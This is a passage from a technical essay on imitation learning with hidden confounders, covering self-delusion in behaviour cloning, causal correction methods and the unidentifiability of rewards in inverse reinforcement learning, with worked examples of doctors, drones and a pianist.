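If someone tells the clone where the prize is, the two calculations agree, because its choice adds no information about the location. The right calculation also depends on the causal order. If a host waits for the choice and then puts the prize in the chosen box, the joint probabilities could be the same as before, but the clone would now be right to be certain that the prize is in its box. Data on boxes and prizes alone are therefore not enough to determine which calculation to use.

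*Do-JEPA* (2026) describes a related problem in models that predict the consequences of actions. These models learn what happened next in the logs, but planning requires predicting what would happen if the planner acted, and prediction error does not reveal the difference.

### Repeated choices and Thompson sampling

Even before any self-delusion, the clone in effect guesses the missing reason. Its first choice comes from

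P(a) = Σ P(a|θ)P(θ),

which is equivalent to drawing a value of θ at random and doing what the demonstrator would do if that value were true. The Alignment Forum essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* points out a practical cost. People who already know something rarely ask about it, so a clone trained on their behaviour will rarely ask either, even when it doesn't know. It will act as confidently as they did on what amounts to a guess, with no sign that anything is wrong.

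Guessing can work well when the clone has many attempts and learns from the results. Thompson sampling is an established strategy of this kind. It draws a hypothesis in proportion to its current probability, acts as though that hypothesis were true, and then updates the probabilities. Ortega and colleagues derive it as the correct way to imitate a better-informed demonstrator. The clone should choose its next action from

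P(aₜ₊₁|do(a₁:ₜ), o₁:ₜ) = Σ P(aₜ₊₁|θ, a₁:ₜ, o₁:ₜ) P(θ|do(a₁:ₜ), o₁:ₜ),

where a₁:ₜ and o₁:ₜ are all the actions and results so far. The results count as evidence about θ, but the clone's own actions don't. Under broad conditions, this policy converges to the demonstrator's.

They illustrated the difference with a slot machine that has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The clone starts by giving every arm a 20% chance of being the best. After one pull, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities that the pulled arm is the best:

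| Result of the pull | Own choice treated as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Pays out | 82% | 43% |
| Pays nothing | 33% | 8% |

If the clone treats its own choice of arm as evidence, an unrewarded pull raises the probability that the arm is best from 20% to 33%. The lack of reward divides the odds that the arm is best by three, but the choice multiplies them by six, because a demonstrator is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one as if it isn't.

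Ortega and colleagues published three runs of 20 pulls for each version of the clone. The version that treated its own choices as evidence settled on the best arm in one run and on a wrong arm in the other two. In one of those two, it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and got five payouts. The version that treated its choices as interventions tried more arms early on and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of each run.

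### Training on recordings and training on the clone's own attempts

A trained network does not choose between these formulas explicitly. It learns whichever use of past actions predicts best in its training data. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied what follows when a hidden context c stays fixed for a whole episode and the history gradually reveals it. If the clone assumes that the demonstrator took all the earlier actions, its belief about the context is

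p(c|history) ∝ p(c) Π π_E(aᵢ|c, sᵢ) T(sᵢ₊₁|sᵢ, aᵢ, c),

where T is the probability of the next situation. If the clone took those actions itself, the correct formula is the same without the factor π_E.

In recordings, someone who knew the context chose every past action, so the best predictor uses those actions as evidence of the context. When the clone acts, its first choice is a guess, but it treats that guess as an informed decision and tends to repeat it. Swamy and colleagues call this latching. It looks like the copycat problem, but it can arise even if the clone reasons correctly from the false premise that the demonstrator chose the clone's earlier actions. More recordings and a larger network do not correct that premise.

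Training on the clone's own attempts stops it from treating its past actions as evidence about the context. The clone acts, and the demonstrator says what they would have done at each point. The past actions in this data are the clone's guesses, which carry none of the demonstrator's private information about the context. Relying on them would make the clone predict the demonstrator's answers badly, so it learns to rely on the feedback instead.

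Swamy and colleagues compared the two formulas on a five-armed problem like Ortega's, varying how often the demonstrator erred and how often the feedback was wrong. After 2,000 steps, the clone that did not treat its own choices as evidence matched the demonstrator wherever the feedback carried any information. The clone that did treat them as evidence matched the demonstrator under some settings and latched under others, with a sharp boundary between the two. In one setting it kept choosing its first arm indefinitely and was right in only a fifth of the episodes. Latching was less likely when the demonstrator erred more often, presumably because each choice was weaker evidence about the best arm.

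They also proved a general bound on the clone's average shortfall per step over a very long episode. For a clone trained on its own attempts, the bound is its eventual mismatch with the demonstrator multiplied by the performance lost in recovering from a mistake. If the history eventually identifies the context and the clone can use it, the shortfall goes to zero. For a clone trained only on recordings, the bound adds up the errors from every step, including the first ones. In some problems the clone does that badly even though its error on the recordings eventually disappears.

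In a test with two simulated robots, the demonstrator knew the target running speed. One clone saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly, and the other learned the target after 200 steps. Giving plain behavioural cloning the last five time steps lowered its average reward on both robots, but caused no sharp decline for clones trained on their own attempts. The drop resembles the Grand Theft Auto V result, in which the clone that saw the car's recent path drove worse, though each method had only four training runs in the robot test.

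### Catastrophic imitation

Latching occurs when the clone has no access to the context. A different problem arises if the clone has access to the context when deployed but the recordings left it out. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) showed that imitation can then produce the worst possible behaviour.

Their "catastrophic imitation" theorem assumes that there are at least as many contexts as actions, and that the context may affect the reward but not how actions change the situation. The clone can try actions in the new environment, but it receives no reward signal and has no information about how common each context was in the recordings. Under these assumptions, two demonstrator policies can produce identical recordings. Each is the best policy for some reward, but at least one earns the lowest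 possible value under the reward for which the other is best.

Suppose hospital records show that 70% of patients received drug A and 30% received drug B, but omit allergies. The doctors may have given B to the 30% of patients who were allergic to A, or they may have given A to exactly the 70% who were allergic to it. Both explanations fit the records perfectly. A clone that acts on the second explanation in a new hospital, where its input includes allergies, will give A to every patient who is allergic to it and to nobody else.

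Anyone who knows what an allergy is would reject the second explanation, but the theorem is about a clone that doesn't know what the doctors were trying to do. The clone could also rule out that explanation if it knew that 30% of the old hospital's patients were allergic, because the explanation requires 70%. If exactly half had been allergic and the drugs had been split evenly, knowing the proportion would not help. The theorem shows that the records are consistent with a disastrous explanation, but not how often training would arrive at one.

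Tennenholtz and colleagues tested a severe version of this problem in a simulated recommender system, using 100 recordings that omitted 20 features of each user. When the mix of users was the same as in the recordings, the clone reached the best possible score. Its score fell as the mix shifted and was disastrous when the mix was a mirror image of the original, even though the clone still succeeded by its own measure of imitation. The researchers note that neither mix was necessarily realistic.

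They also proved that if the reward does not depend on the context, and every context in the new environment also occurred in the recordings, any policy that matches the recorded behaviour is optimal. If the reward differs by at most ε from one that ignores the context, such a policy loses at most 2ε. In one experiment, they hid the positions of walls from recordings of an agent crossing a grid. The clone could see the walls when it moved, and it did about equally well whether or not the distribution of wall positions had changed.

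By this standard, a motive is a difficult kind of hidden context. Fear of lawsuits changes what a doctor wants from a scan without changing the scan's effect on the patient. The invented hospital is an even harder case, because both theorems assume that the recordings include every context the clone will face, and the hospital's records include no case without the threat of a lawsuit.

### Inferring a motive from one's own behaviour

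Ortega and colleagues note that θ could stand for a person's intention or emotional state. If their mathematics extends to motives, a clone might infer a motive from early behaviour, including its own, and then continue in line with it. This is an inference from the theory, since their simulations covered only the slot machine.

Suppose that the 70% scan rate in the invented hospital comes from two kinds of doctor in equal numbers. Anxious doctors scan 90% of uncertain cases and calm ones scan 50%. The records group the orders by shift but do not say which kind of doctor was working. A clone trained on these records starts each shift with a 70% chance of scanning an uncertain case. If it scans all of the first five patients and treats those orders as evidence, the probability that this is an anxious doctor's shift rises to 95%, and its chance of scanning the next patient rises to 88%. If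 it scans only two of the first five, the probability that this is an anxious doctor's shift falls below 3%, and its chance of scanning the next patient falls to about 51%.

Over many long shifts, the clone would behave like an anxious doctor half the time and a calm one the other half, which matches the records. A clone that treated its own choices as interventions would keep scanning 70% of patients on every shift, unlike either kind of doctor. Treating its own choices as evidence was a mistake with the boxes because the clone could be wrong about where the prize was. When the hidden variable is a motive, the same inference can make the clone a more faithful copy of an individual person.

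It would still be a mistake if the doctor had ordered the scan because of something about the patient that wasn't recorded, such as a grey complexion. If the clone ordered a scan by chance, it might then treat that order as evidence that the patient had looked ill, and call a surgeon. A clone trained on ordinary records may make both kinds of inference at once, because the records do not show whether the doctors were acting on a fear, on something they saw, or on both.

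If anxious doctors also requested more consultations and wrote more defensive notes, a clone that had just ordered several scans might start doing both too. It would then make the linked choices we would expect if it had copied the doctors' anxiety. But its scan rate might still not fall when nobody can sue, in which case it would fail the test for a copied motive.

The closest experimental parallel involves mistakes instead of motives. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had language models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, then rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen proportion of errors. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This happened in larger models too, but not in models that reasoned at length before answering. The result fits the idea that a model continues a text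 in the manner of its apparent author, but it does not show that the models inferred anything about an author.

Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to matter little when other observations already reveal the hidden variable. In the invented hospital, a clone that began a shift 95% sure it was replacing a calm doctor would have to order five scans in a row before its confidence fell to 50%.

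## Methods that correct for hidden causes, and what they leave in

Engineers can sometimes correct for a variable missing from the recordings if they know how it affects everything else. Four families of methods do this. They use a causal diagram, earlier states that a temporary disturbance had not yet affected, how the environment responds to a lasting hidden condition, or a combination of history and filtering. Each method's assumptions determine whether the clone copies the demonstrator's motive.

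### When a clone can match the demonstrator's results

Zhang and colleagues ask whether imitation can work at all. They call a demonstrator's results imitable if some policy computed from the recordings would produce the same distribution of outcomes as the demonstrator in every causal model that fits a given graph. The engineers must supply the graph, including its hidden variables, but they do not need a record of the outcome.

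The test has three steps:

1. Delete every arrow that leaves the action X. The paths that still connect X to the outcome Y run through shared causes, not through the action's own effects.
2. Look for a set Z of variables that the clone can see and that together block all of those paths.
3. If such a set exists, train the clone to reproduce P(x|z). If not, no policy computed from the recordings will match the demonstrator in every model.

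Including a variable in Z usually blocks any path that runs through it. The exception is a collider, a variable that two arrows on the path point into. Two switches that each turn on the same lamp may be unrelated, but anyone who sees the lamp lit and one switch off knows that the other is on. The path between the switches is therefore blocked unless Z includes the lamp.

Extra information can make a clone worse. In a simulated motorway task, the recordings also showed whether a car in the left lane was braking. This car was a collider, because the hidden tail light influenced both it and the demonstrator, and the weather influenced both it and the outcome. A clone that ignored the car reproduced the demonstrator's distribution of outcomes almost exactly, with a distance of 0.0018, compared with 0.2937 for a clone that used it.

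When the test fails, a clone may still be able to match the demonstrator's results by using the frequencies in the recordings. Zhang and colleagues look for a surrogate, a recorded variable through which the action has all of its effect on the outcome. In an invented example, the surrogate occurs in 60% of recordings, and would occur 80% of the time if everyone took the action and 40% if nobody did. A clone that takes the action half the time will produce the surrogate at the recorded rate, and so the same outcomes, even if the demonstrator took the action 70% of the time.

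The approach depends on having the right graph, which Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) call a strong assumption in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*. When the hidden cause is a motive, much also depends on what the engineers count as the outcome. The averaging clone could match the doctors' results when the outcome was patients' health alone. If the outcome also includes the doctors' peace of mind, fear of lawsuits affects it directly. The path from scan to fear to outcome is then open, and the results are no longer imitable.

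### Long tasks and a deflected compass

A robot that takes a thousand steps needs a suitable set Z for each step, and with the original procedure these sets grow as the task goes on. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) shorten the calculation by assuming that no influence reaches back more than k steps and that the causal structure is the same at every step. They solve the problem exactly for a graph of k + 1 steps, then apply that solution at successive points throughout the task. They prove that the resulting sets pass the full test if both assumptions hold.

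The main example is a four-legged robot in a windy maze. The demonstrator knows which way the robot is facing, but the clone sees only a compass that the wind deflects. The wind also affects the robot's chances of reaching the goal. Because the compass reading depends on both the robot's direction and the wind, it is a collider, and the method discards it. A second task uses a humanoid robot, earth tremors and a vibration sensor.

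Tagor and colleagues combined the method with plain cloning and with two newer techniques in which the clone also practises in the maze. SQIL gives a reward of 1 for the demonstrator's moves and 0 for the clone's own. IQ-Learn estimates the long-run value of each move so that the values fit what the demonstrator did. After training, the experimenters changed the wind and the tremors. The table shows the percentage of attempts that reached the goal.

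| Task | Demonstrator | Plain cloning | Causal cloning | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, medium maze | 87.6 | 0.0 | 77.9 | 90.7 | 84.3 |
| Four-legged, large maze | 55.9 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 24.7 | 19.1 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

The ordinary versions of SQIL and IQ-Learn also scored zero in both four-legged mazes. The results for the large humanoid maze are too low and uncertain to rank the methods. Before the wind changed, clones that used the compass did about as well as clones that ignored it, and sometimes better, so no test under the original conditions would have exposed the problem.

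A smaller example in the same paper has exact answers. A robot must choose between an exposed route, which works only in calm weather, and a sheltered one, which works 75% of the time in any weather. The wind blows a quarter of the time, so both routes succeed equally often. The demonstrator has no reason to prefer either and takes whichever it is facing, which is the sheltered one two-thirds of the time. The wind reverses the clone's compass. A clone that follows the compass agrees with the demonstrator's choice 75% of the time, more than it could without the compass, and succeeds on 69% of its runs. If the wind starts to blow three-quarters of the time, its success rate drops to 40%. Giving some of the recorded situations more weight in training, a common remedy for distribution shift, would not change what this clone learns.

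In the stronger wind, a clone that ignores the compass and chooses routes in the same proportions as the demonstrator succeeds 58% of the time, as the demonstrator does. A clone that always took the sheltered route would succeed 75% of the time. The graphical method has removed the misleading compass but kept the demonstrator's habit of taking the exposed route one time in three, which lowers the success rate in the new weather although it was harmless in the old.

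### A drone in gusty wind

Instrumental variables, a technique from econometrics, do not require a full causal graph. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise in the holidays, so in the raw data, raising prices appears to increase sales. Fuel costs also change prices, but they do not affect how many people want to fly. An economist can therefore use fuel cost as an "instrument" and learn the real effect of price from the part of its variation that comes from fuel.

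*Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) applied this to demonstrators whose recorded actions contain disturbances lasting more than one step. In one example, a pilot tries to fly a drone straight in a persistent wind, and a clone may learn the swerves as if the pilot had intended them.

A linear version, with invented numbers, shows how this happens. Let sₜ be the drone's distance to the left of its course in metres, and aₜ its recorded sideways movement in the next step:

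aₜ = θsₜ + uₜ, with uₜ = eₜ + eₜ₋₁, and sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + aₜ.

The pilot's rule is θ = −0.5, which means correcting half of the distance at each step. Each gust e pushes the drone in the step when it arrives and again in the next. The gusts are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Substituting the earlier action into the current position gives

sₜ = 0.5sₜ₋₁ + eₜ₋₁ + eₜ₋₂.

The gust eₜ₋₁ has already moved the drone, and it is also part of uₜ, so it is still pushing. A drone that is to the left of its course has probably just met a gust towards the left, which makes the pilot's corrections look weaker than they are. The variance of sₜ works out at 4, and ordinary regression gives

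E[sₜaₜ]/E[sₜ²] = θ + E[sₜuₜ]/E[sₜ²] = −0.5 + 1/4 = −0.25.

A clone that learned this rule would correct only a quarter of the distance. In the same wind, the variance of its position would be 8, compared with 4 for the pilot, so it would typically stray about 41% farther from the course. Longer recordings would make the estimate more precise without removing the error.

The previous position, sₜ₋₁, is a valid instrument because it meets three conditions. It contains gusts only up to eₜ₋₂, so it is independent of uₜ. It affects the current action only through the current position. And it is related to the current position, with a correlation of 0.75. Using it in place of sₜ in the averages gives

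E[sₜ₋₁aₜ]/E[sₜ₋₁sₜ] = θ + E[sₜ₋₁uₜ]/E[sₜ₋₁sₜ] = −0.5 + 0/3 = −0.5,

which is the pilot's rule. Economists often have to argue at length that an instrument is valid. Here, as Swamy (2022), in *Causal confounds in sequential decision making*, points out, the order of events supplies one for free, because a later disturbance cannot affect an earlier state.

Neural networks need a more general version of the calculation. Swamy and colleagues look for a policy whose errors average zero for every value of the earlier state:

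E[aₜ − π(sₜ) | sₜ₋₁] = 0.

DoubIL and ResiduIL are two methods for learning the demonstrator's policy without the influence of hidden wind gusts. DoubIL first trains an ordinary clone, then runs it for one step in a simulator from each recorded state. The simulated next states contain new gusts instead of the recorded ones. A second clone then learns to predict the recorded next action from the simulated next state, so no gust affects both the state and the action. ResiduIL needs no simulator. It trains a clone until a second network can't predict the clone's errors from the earlier state.

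In simulated lunar landing and two robot-running tasks, both methods came closer to the demonstrator's policy than ordinary cloning did. With enough data, they nearly matched the demonstrator's performance on the two running tasks. The experimenters had added the disturbances themselves, so the methods' assumptions held by design. Engineers with real data can look for such disturbances by comparing an ordinary clone with a corrected one. In the linear example, the two clones' actions differ by 0.25sₜ, which is the average disturbance at that position.

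Longer-lasting disturbances are harder to remove. If a gust lasts ten steps, a valid instrument must come from before it began, and older states carry less information about the present. In the example, the correlation between an earlier state and the current position falls from 0.75 one step back to about 0.0015 ten steps back.

### A motive in place of the wind

Now suppose there is no wind, but the pilot is nervous about a power line beside the course and keeps away from it for the whole flight. The motive adds a constant m to every action:

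aₜ = −0.5sₜ + m.

The line is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, so m varies between flights and averages zero. On a flight with m = 1, the drone settles two metres to the left, where the correction of −1 exactly cancels the motive. In general it settles at 2m and then flies straight, so the recorded movement is zero wherever the drone is. The instrument gives

θ + E[sₜ₋₁m]/E[sₜ₋₁sₜ] = −0.5 + 2Var(m)/4Var(m) = 0.

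Ordinary regression gives the same answer. A clone trained with either method would learn never to correct its position. Using a state from a hundred steps earlier as the instrument would not help, because every state after the drone has settled contains m. The instrument has to come from before the disturbance began, and the recordings include nothing from that time.

The result is different if the power line is always on the right, so that m is the same on every flight. If gusts again make the position vary, the earlier positions, measured as deviations from their averages, are again a valid instrument and recover θ = −0.5. The rest of the action averages m, which becomes the intercept of the clone's rule. The clone steers as well as the pilot and always flies a distance of 2m to the left.

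If someone removed the power line, the pilot would return to the centre, but the clone would stay off-centre because it learned a fixed intercept rather than a response to power lines. Similarly, the averaging clone in the invented hospital keeps scanning 70% of uncertain cases even where nobody can sue. A correction for disturbances can thus preserve a motive's effect on behaviour without giving the clone the motive.

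### Inferring a condition that stays fixed

Other methods are designed for hidden variables that stay constant throughout an episode. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who slow down because they have heard a forecast of ice. A self-driving car that imitates them without the forecast might infer from its own speed that the road is clear. This is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, and one known remedy is to let the clone act while the demonstrator says what they would have done. Vuorio and colleagues wanted a remedy that works without consulting the demonstrator.

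Their method has four steps:

1. The clone explores the environment, and an inference network learns to summarise the hidden condition c from how the environment responds. The clone doesn't know c, so its own choices provide no evidence about it.
2. The same network reads the demonstrator's recordings and estimates c for each one.
3. A policy learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation and the estimated c.
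4. In use, the clone updates its estimate of c after every step and acts on it.

Ideally, the network's belief follows the earlier formula for a hidden context, without the factor for the demonstrator's choices:

p(c|history) ∝ p(c) Π p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ, c).

Vuorio and colleagues also proved that recordings can be enough without exploration, but only if each recording is infinitely long and includes every combination of situation and action infinitely often.

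In Ortega's slot-machine problem, the clone's behaviour closely matched the ideal calculation. Three simulated control tasks were harder: a lunar lander whose left and right engines might be swapped, a robot with a secret target speed, and a four-legged robot with a secret destination. An ordinary clone with a memory did much worse than one that was told the hidden condition. In two of the tasks, the new method did as well as training with a demonstrator who answered queries, and it came close in the third. Data was not scarce in these tests, because programs generated new demonstrations throughout training.

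The clone can find out whether the controls are swapped by firing an engine, but it can't find out what speed the demonstrator wanted just by running at different speeds. It could infer the target speed only because the experimenters gave it a noisy signal of whether it was running too fast or too slowly. They gave a similar signal for the destination.

Most motives, like the target speed, don't affect how the environment responds to an action. Patients respond to a scan in the same way whether or not the doctor fears lawsuits, so every factor in the product is the same for a frightened doctor as for a calm one. The clone's belief about the motive therefore stays at p(c) however long it acts, and it will behave like an average of the two doctors. It could do better if its surroundings contained some trace of the motive, such as a reminder about recent lawsuits in the patient's file.

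### Private knowledge and passing disturbances together

Real recordings may contain both private knowledge and passing disturbances. Shao and colleagues combine the two problems, using the equation aₜ = π_E(sₜ, uₜᵒ) + uₜᵋ, in which uₜᵒ is private knowledge and uₜᵋ is a disturbance. Since the clone cannot see uₜᵒ, the best it can aim for is the demonstrator's average response given the history hₜ:

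π_h(hₜ) = E[π_E(sₜ, uₜᵒ) | hₜ].

Plain cloning on the history would learn this average plus whatever the history reveals about the disturbance. To remove the second part, Shao and colleagues assume that disturbances k steps apart are independent and that each one simply adds to the action. History that ends k steps ago is then a valid instrument, and the policy must satisfy

E[aₜ − π_h(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0.

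The DML-IL algorithm corrects for hidden disturbances in two stages. First, a roll-out model learns to take the history up to k steps ago and generate a continuation to the present. The policy then learns to predict the next action from these generated histories, which do not contain the particular disturbances in the recordings. It can still infer the demonstrator's private knowledge from the older part of the history if that knowledge changes slowly.

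They proved that over T steps the clone's total shortfall is at most

T²(Cεν + 2δ).

Here ε is the error that remains in the equation above, ν measures how weak the instrument is, and C depends on the distribution of the disturbances. The term δ measures how much of the private knowledge the history does not reveal. More recordings can reduce ε, but not δ. The value of ν provably never falls as k increases, so longer-lasting disturbances can loosen the bound but not tighten it.

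Researchers tested DML-IL on simulated airline pricing and on three simulated robots that had to run at a changing target speed. The demonstrators knew the seasonal demand or the target speed, and the researchers added disturbances to the states and actions. With 40 recordings of 500 steps each, plain cloning did little better than random behaviour in the pricing task, whether or not it used the history. ResiduIL removed much of the disturbance but could not infer the demonstrators' private knowledge, and DML-IL did best. Its advantage in pricing almost disappeared when disturbances lasted 20 steps, because history from that far back contained little information about current demand.

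The engineers have to choose k, and they generally cannot confirm from the data that they chose correctly. Shao and colleagues tested wrong choices in a setting where the true k was 10. On their scale, 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the demonstrator's performance without disturbances.

| k given to the algorithm | Running robot | Airline pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
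| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Choosing too large a k is safer, but it weakens the instrument. Because k must be shorter than the episode, the method cannot filter out a hidden influence that lasts the whole episode, such as a doctor's bad mood in records that each cover one shift. The method also assumes that hidden influences only add a fixed amount. Shao and colleagues warn that it therefore does not suit some fields, especially healthcare, where this assumption often fails. For example, a fear of lawsuits that mattered only for borderline headaches would violate it.

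Their theory also defines success by a reward that can depend on the demonstrator's private knowledge but not on the disturbances. If a doctor's fear counts as private knowledge, a clone that doesn't act on it falls short, and δ measures part of the shortfall. This is reasonable for seasonal demand, which a good pricing clone should take into account. But the equation doesn't distinguish knowledge that makes the demonstrator better at the job from a fear that makes them worse at it. The method is designed to reproduce both, whether or not the demonstrator is aware of the fear.

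### What would separate an unwanted motive

These methods can remove short-lived noise and some misleading cues, but not an unwanted motive that never changes. Engineers need information missing from the original recordings to remove that motive.

One way to separate out the motive is to use data in which it varies. If the pilot's flights differ in m and the gusts are blowing, engineers can subtract each flight's average position and action before using the instrument. This recovers θ = −0.5, and the average of aₜ + 0.5sₜ over a long flight then gives that flight's m. In the invented hospital, the engineers could add orders from a place where patients cannot sue and use a liability flag to mark which orders came from where patients can. A clone trained on both sets would learn to scan 70% of uncertain cases with the flag on and 50% with it off, and the engineers could then leave the flag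 off everywhere. As in the military study, the patients in the two places would have to be comparable.

Deliberate changes are more reliable than differences that happen to exist. Pfrommer and colleagues assume that engineers can set the starting state of each demonstration. A statistical test then checks whether any part of that state is related both to a cue, such as the brake light, and to the demonstrator's later actions. If so, the clone keeps the cue; otherwise, the method hides it. They designed the method for misleading cues, but researchers could study a motive similarly by randomly giving some doctors legal immunity before the recordings start.

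Variation shows how much the motive changes behaviour, but not which behaviour is better. Flying two metres from a power line could be nervousness or sensible clearance, and the drop from 70% to 50% could mean fewer wasted scans or more missed bleeds. The engineers also need a standard of competence, such as a clinical guideline, a safe distance or a measure of patients' health. For example, Frakes and Gruber used data on patients' outcomes as well as doctors' choices to find that immunity reduced spending with no measurable harm.

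Pfrommer and colleagues build a small part of such a standard into their method by assuming that a demonstrator responds only to cues that reflect the real state of the system. If a pilot flinched whenever a faulty display flickered for no reason, their test should find no link between the flicker and the starting state, and the display would be left out of the clone's inputs. But the test would not remove the influence of the pilot's fear of the power line, because the power line is really there.

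## Why behaviour alone does not reveal a motive

A pilot who always flies two metres from a power line might be nervous or might be keeping a sensible distance, and the flight records fit both explanations. Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to choose between such explanations. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a numerical statement of what an agent is trying to achieve, and searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and searches for the reward function. Several theorems show that recordings of behaviour are not enough to find it, so engineers cannot use recordings alone to identify a demonstrator's motives, keep the useful ones and drop the rest. The reasons also apply to clones that never infer a reward.

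### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the problem in 2000. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their basic theorem. A policy π is optimal for a reward R if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward for arriving in each state, and I is the identity matrix. P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states when the agent follows the policy or takes action a, respectively. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to a reward that comes one step later. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the expected sum of discounted rewards from each state under the policy, so the inequality means that no action leads to a higher expected sum than the action the policy takes.

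A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because someone who cares about nothing has no reason to prefer one policy over another. Multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same amount in every state, doesn't change which policy is optimal. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in cents instead of dollars. The ambiguity that matters is between substantively different rewards that make the same policy optimal in the environment where the behaviour was recorded.

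In one example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding. But if the agent passes through a second square, y, whenever y lies on a shortest path, y might be rewarding too, though less so. Moving the walls can show which explanation is right. In one rearranged maze, the agent chooses y over x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, which shows that y is rewarding in itself and roughly how rewarding it is.

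An experimenter who could rearrange the environment at will would need few experiments to work out an agent's rewards. The experimenter would first find the best and worst states by making the agent choose between pairs. For every other state, the experimenter would then offer a choice between staying there and gambling on the best or the worst, and adjust the odds until the agent was indifferent. One experiment can test many states, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Amin and Singh accept that nobody has this much control over a real agent's surroundings. Recordings from a single environment gave poor results. In simulated mazes where the largest reward was 10, the best of more than a thousand single-maze attempts misjudged some square's reward by more than 5 on average.

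### Noisy choices leave the future free

People do not always take the best action, and their mistakes carry information. Someone who picks the better of two options 90% of the time probably sees a bigger difference between them than someone who picks it 60% of the time. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how far this helps. Their demonstrator takes better actions more often, according to

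π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ), with Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[V(s′)].

Q is the value of taking an action, including everything that follows from it, and V is the value of being in a situation before choosing. The number λ sets how noisy the choices are. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

We can learn π from long recordings, but not V. Cao and colleagues proved that putting any function V into this formula gives a reward for which such a demonstrator would follow the recorded policy. Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state add up to one, so one number per state remains free.

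In an invented example, a pianist practises on 75% of the evenings before a concert and rests on the others. Let e be how much more she enjoys practising than resting, and let c be how much worse the concert will be for her if she has not practised. With λ = 1, her choices show only that

e + γc = log(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10.

The pianist might love playing, dread embarrassing herself, or both. With γ = 0.9, the three explanations in the table fit what she does in the evenings equally well. They give different predictions about what she would do if the promoter cancelled the concert, and about how another pianist would act if she had the same reward but cared less about tomorrow (γ = 0.5).

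| Explanation | e | c | Practises before a concert | Concert cancelled | Same reward, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 1.10 | 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Half of each | 0.55 | 0.61 | 75% | 63% | 70% |
| Fear | 0 | 1.22 | 75% | 50% | 65% |

In the formula, the next day's V is the same whether or not she has practised if her motive is enjoyment, but lower when she hasn't practised if her motive is fear. Her behaviour depends on both an action's immediate value and its later value, and we cannot separate the two by observing her in a single set of circumstances.

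### What a second set of circumstances adds

Changing the weight of the future lets us tell the two motives apart. If the second pianist practises 64.8% of the time (65% in the table), then e + 0.5c ≈ 0.61. Subtracting this from the first equation gives 0.4c ≈ 0.49, so c is about 1.22 and e is about zero, which means both pianists practise out of fear. Cancelling the concert would also have worked, because it removes c from the equation.

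Cao and colleagues proved a general version. The behaviour of two demonstrators with the same reward but different discount factors, or in different environments, determines that reward up to an added constant. This requires that their situations differ enough and that their actions have sufficiently varied effects on what happens next. The pianists' problem is too simple to meet these conditions. Their behaviour reveals the difference in reward between a prepared and an unprepared concert, but raising both rewards by the same small amount would not change how they spend the evening.

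Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put this condition in a form that is easy to check. With two demonstrators and n states, there are 2n unknown values, one for each demonstrator in each state. The demonstrators' recorded choices give a set of linear equations in these unknowns, and the reward is identifiable exactly when the equations leave only the added constant undetermined. The condition held in all 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions.

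Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the reward if part of the situation changes on its own, whatever anyone does. If pianists are happier on sunny days, no collection of practice records will show it, because practising does not affect the weather. This matters less than it may seem, because a preference that no action can serve does not affect choices. In a simulated grid with wind, four demonstrators who had faced different winds were enough to predict the best behaviour under any other wind, although the reward remained ambiguous. In a model of a company's investment decisions, recordings from two mildly volatile markets were enough to predict behaviour in a far more volatile one.

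Rolland and colleagues state that such predictions work exactly when observing one more demonstrator in the new environment would add no information about the reward beyond what the existing recordings provide. The condition fails for an evening when the concert is cancelled if every recorded evening preceded a concert. It also fails for a hospital without lawsuits if every recorded order came from a hospital with lawsuits.

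These theorems assume that every demonstrator has the same reward, which would be false if we pooled demonstrations from a fearful pianist and one who loves playing. They also assume that the observer knows how each demonstrator turns a reward into choices, and this assumption is harder to give up.

### When the way people plan is also unknown

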